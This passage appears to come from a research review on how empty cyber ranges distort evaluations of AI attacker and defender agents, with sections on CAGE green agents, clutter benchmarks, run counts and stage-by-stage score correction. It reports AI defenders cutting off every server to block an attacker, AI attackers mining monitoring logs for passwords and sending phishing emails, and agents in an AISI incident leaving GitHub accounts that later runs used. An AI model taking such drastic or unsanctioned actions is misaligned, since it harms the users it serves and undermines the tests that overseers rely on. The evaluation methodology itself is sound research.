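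On Scenario B, the defended sessions were much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed before, although the researchers ended them because the attacker had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of about 4 hours, the attacker had taken only 3 machines. The result for Opus 4.6 as defender is still fairly convincing, since it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The result for alias2-mini is not convincing, because that model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

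The paper reports only one run for most set-ups, which is too few to give reliable success rates, and the researchers call for repeated runs and statistical evaluation. They work for the companies that make the agents and the ranges, though the paper declares no competing interests.

### Would users have hidden this attacker?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the defenders but describe no simulated employees in either condition. Their attacker had instructions to blend in with normal traffic and work during business hours. Without employees, there was little normal traffic to blend in with, and business hours made no difference.

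The agent's scans on Scenario B set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. At the rate in the earlier example, a busy office would produce about 22 false alerts in that time, so more than 99% of the alerts would still have been real. Employees' activity would probably not have hidden this attacker, but it could have hidden one that logged in twice with a stolen password and copied a single file. A range without users can't show how much better such an attacker would do in an office. The researchers say their agent's noisiness probably led them to overestimate how well defenders detect attacks.

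Monitoring also exposed a password to the attacker. In Scenario A, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain's passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, searched the records of executed commands and found the defender's password changes, including an administrator's new password in plain text. In a populated range, those records would also contain commands run by employees and scheduled tasks. An agent that searches for password changes would still find the password quickly, but one that reads the log from the beginning might not.

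In the Scenario B run against alias2-mini, the attacker sent 21 emails designed to run malicious code in the recipient's webmail. The researchers list the lack of user interaction among the reasons the emails failed. No employee opened the emails, so the run doesn't show whether they would have worked.

### Defence by disconnection

On EnterpriseA, the attacker collected no flags when every machine had a defender, or when one central defender controlled them all. In both cases the defenders had set the firewalls to reject all connections, which made every server unreachable. The cheapest of these defences cost $1.31 in model usage.

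Under the sample instructions for an MHBench defender, keeping services running is critical. But the score was based only on flags, and nobody on the network was trying to use the servers, so taking them offline would not have lowered the score. A real company would consider an outage of all ten web servers and all ten databases a disaster, possibly a worse one than the attack.

A populated range can therefore test whether a defence disrupts users too much, as well as whether it works. Cutting off a clerk's computer stops the clerk's work, and cutting off a file server stops the work of everyone who needs it. Nyberg and colleagues counted such disruption against their automated defenders.

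Background activity also affects how capable an attacker appears. If a defender can disconnect everything without disrupting anyone's work, the attacker will look weaker than it would in an office, where the defender has to hesitate. The attacker will also look weaker if there are no harmless events to confuse the defender. But employees can help the defence by reporting signs of an attack, so leaving them out doesn't always favour the defender.

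### Green agents

The best-known tests that penalise defenders for interrupting users are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for AI defenders. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, started the series in 2021. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. The fourth opened in February 2024 and returned to an office-like network, set at a military base.

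The challenges run in CybORG, a simulator that records each machine's state and applies rules for how actions change it, without running real machines. Defenders are called blue agents, attackers red agents and ordinary users green agents. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers' guide, at each step a green agent randomly chooses to work on its own machine, contact a server or do nothing. An episode has 500 steps, and each part of the network has between 3 and 10 users' machines.

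Green agents make the defenders' task harder in several ways:

- Each time a green agent works or contacts a server, there is a 1% chance that the action raises a false alert.
- Local work also has a small chance of letting an attacker in, for example because the user opened a fraudulent email. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which puts language models in the defenders' place, describes this as giving the attacker access to a random machine. Contacting a server that the attacker already controls can let the attacker in too.
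- The defenders lose points when a green agent can't work or can't reach a server.

False alerts give a stealthy attacker an advantage it wouldn't have on an empty network. Suppose 50 green agents in the defended areas act at every step. Their 25,000 actions produce about 250 false alerts per episode. Red agents can scan a machine quickly, in one step with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or slowly, in three steps with a 25% chance. If red agents make 100 quick scans, they add about 75 true alerts, and 23% of the alerts from scans and green agents are real. With 100 slow scans, the share falls to 9%. Without green agents, slow scans would still cause fewer alerts, but every alert would be real.

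False alerts also take up the defenders' time. A blue agent needs two steps to analyse a machine. If the five blue agents share the 250 false alerts equally and analyse every one, each agent uses 100 of its 500 steps on false alerts.

Defenders can never remove attackers for good, because phishing can let them back in. TTCP lists the phishing rate as a setting but doesn't give its value. Even at 0.1% per local action, with half of the 25,000 actions being local work, users would give attackers about a dozen new chances to get in per episode. The rules limit this by allowing only one red agent in each zone, although that agent can control several machines.

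### When is it worth restoring a machine?

A blue agent's most drastic remedy is Restore, which returns a machine to a known good state. Restore takes five steps, during which the machine's user can't work. The penalty for a failed attempt at local work is one point in most areas, but ten in an operational zone during its mission, the same as for a successful attack there.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that every Restore also carries a one-point penalty of its own. The organisers' penalty tables don't list it, but the simulator's code describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime.

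Suppose a defender receives an alert about a machine in an active operational zone, and its user will try to work in two of the next five steps. Restoring the machine costs 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 points. If p is the chance that the alert is real and D is the number of points an intruder there would go on to cost, restoring pays only if

pD > 21

With quick scans, p is 23% in the example above, so D must exceed 91 points, or about nine successful attacks. With slow scans, p is 9% and D must exceed 231 points. Without green agents, p is 100% and the penalty for restoring is one point, so the defender should restore the machine at the first alert even if the intruder would succeed only once. A defender trained without green agents would therefore learn to restore machines far too readily for an office. With green agents, the defender may do better to analyse the machine first, which takes two steps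 but doesn't stop the user's work.

Restore penalties make up much of the score in practice. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP ordered about 77 restores per episode, and the one-point penalty for each restore alone made up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert ordered about 37 and scored 50.89 points better, with 40.3 of those points coming from its lower restore penalties. By one criterion, only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct, although Rice and colleagues show that this figure depends on whether one judges a restore by the machine's true state or by the evidence the defender had.

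They also found that if a blue agent orders a Restore while it is still busy with something else, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts the point. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops KEEP from giving such orders, its score fell by almost 100 points per episode, nearly all of it from these penalties. No user lost any work because of the discarded orders, so a flat penalty is a poor substitute for counting what users failed to do.

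The rates of false alerts and phishing are settings in the simulator, so a researcher could run the same defender with careless users, careful users or none. In the comparisons described here, Rice and colleagues changed the attackers and defenders but not the green agents.

Green agents are much simpler than the simulated users on a cyber range. They have no mailboxes or passwords to steal, and they choose their actions at random and follow no daily schedule. A real defender can restore a clerk's computer at three in the morning without disturbing anyone, but CAGE has no quiet period in which to do this. The standard attacker is a script that chooses from a short list of actions, so the challenge doesn't test whether an AI agent can find its way through a Windows network.

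However, the scoring would work on a range with real machines. GHOSTS clients already report task results, so a tester could deduct points from the defender whenever the defender's actions stop a simulated clerk from saving a workbook or loading a page. On EnterpriseA, such a count would have shown nearly every task that needed a server failing within minutes of the defenders' arrival.

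## How large is the distortion, and how could it be measured?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the same AI agent on quiet and populated versions of the same range. The size of the distortion is therefore unknown, and so is its direction for any particular range. Few ranges are set up for such a test. Lamp and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 8% of cyber ranges prioritized realistic traffic.

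The available evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than the users. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues added decoys, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders, and Dunagan and colleagues calculated routes through a network without attacking it. Two other experiments are more relevant because they gave AI agents increasing amounts of clutter.

### Harmless services on a single machine

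*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TermiBench, a set of target machines that each run one vulnerable service. Some machines run only that service, while others also run one, three, five or seven harmless services, chosen at random from 14 applications that are common on the internet. The agent starts with only the target's address range and has to gain control of the machine.

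The researchers gave each agent five attempts at each of 230 machines and counted a success if at least one attempt worked. The table shows the results for their own agent, TermiAgent, with three models.

| Harmless services | Machines | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30% | 57% | 40% |
| 1 | 50 | 42% | 62% | 40% |
| 3 | 50 | 42% | 60% | 42% |
| 5 | 50 | 34% | 52% | 58% |
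| 7 | 50 | 46% | 48% | 72% |

The table leaves out a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, because its published counts add up to 111 successes while the paper gives a total of 131.

The results show no consistent effect of clutter. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with more services, but Qwen3-30B did much better, and it's hard to see how harmless services could help an agent break in. The machines differed from one level of clutter to the next, so the seven-service group may have contained more of the weaknesses that Qwen3-30B was good at exploiting.

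Counting the best of five attempts could also hide an effect. If an agent's success rate in a single attempt falls from 60% to 30%, its chance of at least one success in five falls only from 99% to 83%.

Mai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B without TermiAgent's memory system, which selects the relevant parts of the record for each decision. Successes fell from 118 to 39. The largest drop, nearly 20, was on machines with seven harmless services, and the researchers conclude that memory is critical on complex machines. But the agent had also succeeded most often on those machines when it had the memory system. It lost just over half of those successes, compared with more than 70% on the other machines, so these figures don't show that clutter makes memory more important.

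TermiBench has no simulated users, and each test ends once the agent controls a single machine. It therefore can't show how user sessions or password changes affect an attack.

### Clutter in office work

*DuMateBench* (2026) tests agents on office tasks rather than attacks, but its design is closer to a paired comparison because the tasks stay the same while the clutter increases. The researchers added backups, old versions, duplicated text, and files with conflicting or corrupted content. At the highest clutter level, they did this for up to ten files per task.

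Between the normal and the most cluttered condition, Hermes lost 20.1 percentage points, Claude Code 18.5, OpenCode 10.5, OpenClaw 9.5 and DuMate 1.7. All five agent systems used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the variation probably comes from the software around the model, such as how that software searches and what it keeps in the model's context. DuMate shares its name with the benchmark, so its result in particular needs independent confirmation.

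An attacker on a company's shared drive would face far more than ten cluttered files. Still, the spread suggests that a correction measured with one agent system may not apply to another, even if both use the same model.

### Separating the layers

The missing experiment would be easiest to run on a range that already has simulated users, because turning activity off takes less work than building it. On the range Nyberg and colleagues used, simulated employees follow schedules for exchanging mail, visiting internal websites, using remote desktops and opening files, and a simulated administrator occasionally connects to machines. To make a quiet version, the tester would switch off the schedules and restore the machines from copies made before the users started work, because their old mail and files would otherwise remain.

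Both versions of the test need the same machines, planted weaknesses, goal, agent and budget. The agent also needs to use exactly the same model version, since later versions of a model can perform differently, as AISI notes. The tester should mix the runs of both tests in random order, so that if the model's provider changes something partway through, the change affects both.

Comparing a completely quiet range with a fully populated one would show the overall effect but not which layers cause it. The tester has to add each layer separately to find that out.

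| Layer | What to add | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored clutter | Old files, mail and dormant accounts | Working passwords and other new ways in |
| Live traffic | Requests that a program sends between machines | Logged-in users |
| User sessions | Logins and logouts at realistic times | Mail, browsing and new files |
| Changing state | Restarts, password changes, moved files | New user sessions |
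| Monitoring | A detector and a defender who acts on its alerts | Simulated employees |

The layers can't be separated perfectly. A login, for example, always causes some traffic to the domain controller. Testing with clutter that contains no working passwords also measures only the added effort of searching, whereas real clutter sometimes helps the attacker. A second cluttered version could include useful leftovers at a realistic rate, but it would no longer have the same weaknesses as the quiet range.

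Sessions raise a similar problem if the quiet range has a planted password in place of an administrator's session. If the tester adds the session and keeps the password, the agent has two routes, and its success rate will probably rise. The tester could instead replace the password with the session. Both comparisons are useful, but only the second shows whether the password was a fair substitute.

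Some layers matter only in combination. For example, false alarms come from harmless activity, so the tester has to try monitoring both with and without simulated employees.

A design that needs fewer runs switches each layer on in a random half of them, independently of the other layers. Eighty runs then provide about 40 with each layer and 40 without it, so the same runs measure all five effects. This works well only if the effects roughly add up, and 80 runs are too few to study many combinations. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian regression to estimate how 12 features of the environment affect models' unsanctioned behaviour. A similar regression could estimate each layer's effect on an attack, along with its uncertainty.

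A simulator would be cheaper than real machines but can leave out the effects being studied. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes one that represents user activity only as a rate of false alarms. This simulator could help researchers study monitoring, but its users have no credentials for an attacker to steal.

### What to record

All 19 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed report whether the agent succeeded, but only six divide the attack into smaller tasks. Measuring these tasks separately matters here because background clutter could make reconnaissance harder while simulated users' sessions make credential theft easier. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) uses a chain of nine steps to measure partial progress when full success is rare. Its scenario begins with an administrator already logged in to a machine the attacker controls, so it doesn't test whether an agent can wait for that login.

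For each stage, the tester should record whether the agent completed it, how long it took and how many tokens it used. AISI already plots the average number of completed steps against tokens used. Such a plot also shows roughly how the agent would have done with a smaller budget, as long as it doesn't adjust its pace to the limit. The budget matters because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. If clutter makes such an agent use 20 million extra tokens, its success rate under that limit falls, but with a larger budget it may succeed just as often and only use more tokens.

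Before the first run, the builder needs to list every account, machine and password that leads nowhere. A program can then count the commands and tokens that the agent uses on these false leads. To count alerts, the builder needs a detector with the same settings in every version. In the versions without monitoring, the detector can record alerts without anyone responding to them.

The tester should also choose the main measure in advance. With five layers, several stages and five measures, some difference will probably look significant by chance.

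### Ways the comparison can go wrong

Simulated users may open an unplanned attack route, as when Bennouna's automatic logins left readable passwords behind. Zero Energy had an unplanned route even without any known simulated users, so testers have to check how the attacker got in on each successful run.

A control version can reveal this problem. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) studies source-code decoys, each an apparent vulnerability behind a condition that is never true but hard to rule out. The researchers removed each component in turn, then inserted harmless code behind an obviously false condition to measure the effect of adding any code at all. The equivalent on a range is to install the software for simulated users but give it no tasks. If agents succeed more often on this version than on the quiet one, the software itself is probably helping them.

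Simulated users can also break the intended route. A clerk's scheduled password change might invalidate the password the builder planted, or a restart might permanently stop the vulnerable service. The populated range would then look harder because the attack had become impossible. Before the test, a script should follow the intended route at several times of day to check that it still works. After the GitHub incident, AISI's *Incident Report* announced extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no such route existed.

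Scripts that run faster than real employees can make a test too easy or too hard for the attacker. Overly frequent logins make credentials too easy to steal, while hourly password changes make stolen passwords stop working unrealistically soon. Testers should publish the rate of each event so that readers can compare it with the rate in a real office.

Populated runs that share a random seed aren't independent, because the same lucky login may help the agent in all of them. When m runs share each seed and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

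1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.2, 40 runs spread over eight seeds give about as much information as 22 independent runs, while 40 runs with one seed give less than five independent runs would. It's best to give each run its own seed and to reuse the same set of seeds in the other populated versions.

Runs can also influence each other through anything that survives a reset. In AISI's incident, one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Isolation prevents this only if the tester also resets the range's mail, websites and file servers.

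If an agent always succeeds on a range, its success rate won't reveal added difficulty unless the increase is large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy, which would be a poor baseline because a populated version might only slow the agent down. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so its success rate can reveal added help but not added difficulty. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, so its success rate could rise or fall.

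### How many runs?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs on the quiet range and 30% on the populated one. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of runs needed on each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09, or about 40 runs per version. Stricter formulas give as many as 49.

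Published range tests usually have 10 to 12 runs per model. With that many runs on each version, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the same fall. AISI found a difference of exactly this size between the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, with ten runs each.

The table prices each experiment at $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy.

| Success rate, quiet to populated | Runs per version | Total runs | Model usage |
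|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 20 | 40 | $6,720 |
| 60% to 30% | 40 | 80 | $13,440 |
| 60% to 45% | 171 | 342 | $57,456 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 770 | $129,360 |

The price per run is only a rough guide. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run cost about $50, and Help Net Security reports a median of $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones, because the agent continues until its budget runs out. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token, a 100-million-token run costs about $230. If 44 of the 80 runs fail after using that many tokens, the total rises to about $16,200.

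Time is also a constraint. Eighty runs of 15.4 hours each would take 51 days one after another, or about a week if split across eight copies of the range.

Testers could save some runs by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents software that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It cut planned runs by 57% to 97% on public benchmarks, but an experiment with only 80 runs has fewer it can skip. Testers shouldn't stop as soon as the difference becomes statistically significant, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

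Eighty runs can show that the success rate falls, but not precisely how far. If the agent succeeds in 24 of 40 quiet runs and 12 of 40 populated ones, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 9 to 51 percentage points. Narrowing this to 10 points either side of the estimate would take about 173 runs per version and cost roughly $58,000.

### Correcting a published score

Suppose the experiment gives the following results. Each percentage is the number of runs that complete a stage divided by the number that reach it. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% success rate means odds of 9.

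| Stage | Quiet | Populated | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 90% | 75% | Divided by 3 |
| Credential theft | 40% | 60% | Multiplied by 2.25 |
| Lateral movement | 80% | 67% | Divided by 2 |
| Whole attack | 29% | 30% | |

Simulated users made two stages harder and one easier, but the overall success rate hardly changed. A tester who recorded only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that simulated users make no difference.

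Evaluators can then adjust other models' quiet-range scores stage by stage. Applying the changes to the odds of success keeps every result below 100%. Models A and B both complete the attack in 36% of quiet runs, but they tend to fail at different stages.

| Stage | A, quiet | A, corrected | B, quiet | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 50% | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| Credential theft | 90% | 95% | 50% | 69% |
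| Lateral movement | 80% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Whole attack | 36% | 16% | 36% | 35% |

Model A's score falls by more than half and model B's barely changes, so no single multiplier could correct both. A multiplier also wouldn't work on a range with a different mix of stages. Sessions might change little on Zero Energy, where technical research mattered most, but they could decide the result on a range that depends on an administrator's login.

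Effects can vary even within one network. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) found that decoys sharply reduced the number of attacks that gained administrator-level control, but more decoys didn't always mean fewer successful attacks. For one of the two defenders, this was almost entirely because the decoys were unevenly spread. Most attacks on the part of the network with users' machines met no decoys, while attacks on the enterprise part always met at least one.

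The stage-by-stage correction assumes that activity changes the odds equally for every agent, but the *DuMateBench* results make this doubtful. Testers should therefore measure the changes with at least two agents and, if the results differ, give a range of corrected scores.

Later stages also need extra runs, because fewer attacks reach them. In the example, only about 14 of 40 quiet runs and 18 of 40 populated runs reach lateral movement. Those that do may have found unusually good credentials, which would bias the comparison. The tester can avoid both problems by starting additional runs at that stage, with the same stolen account in each version.
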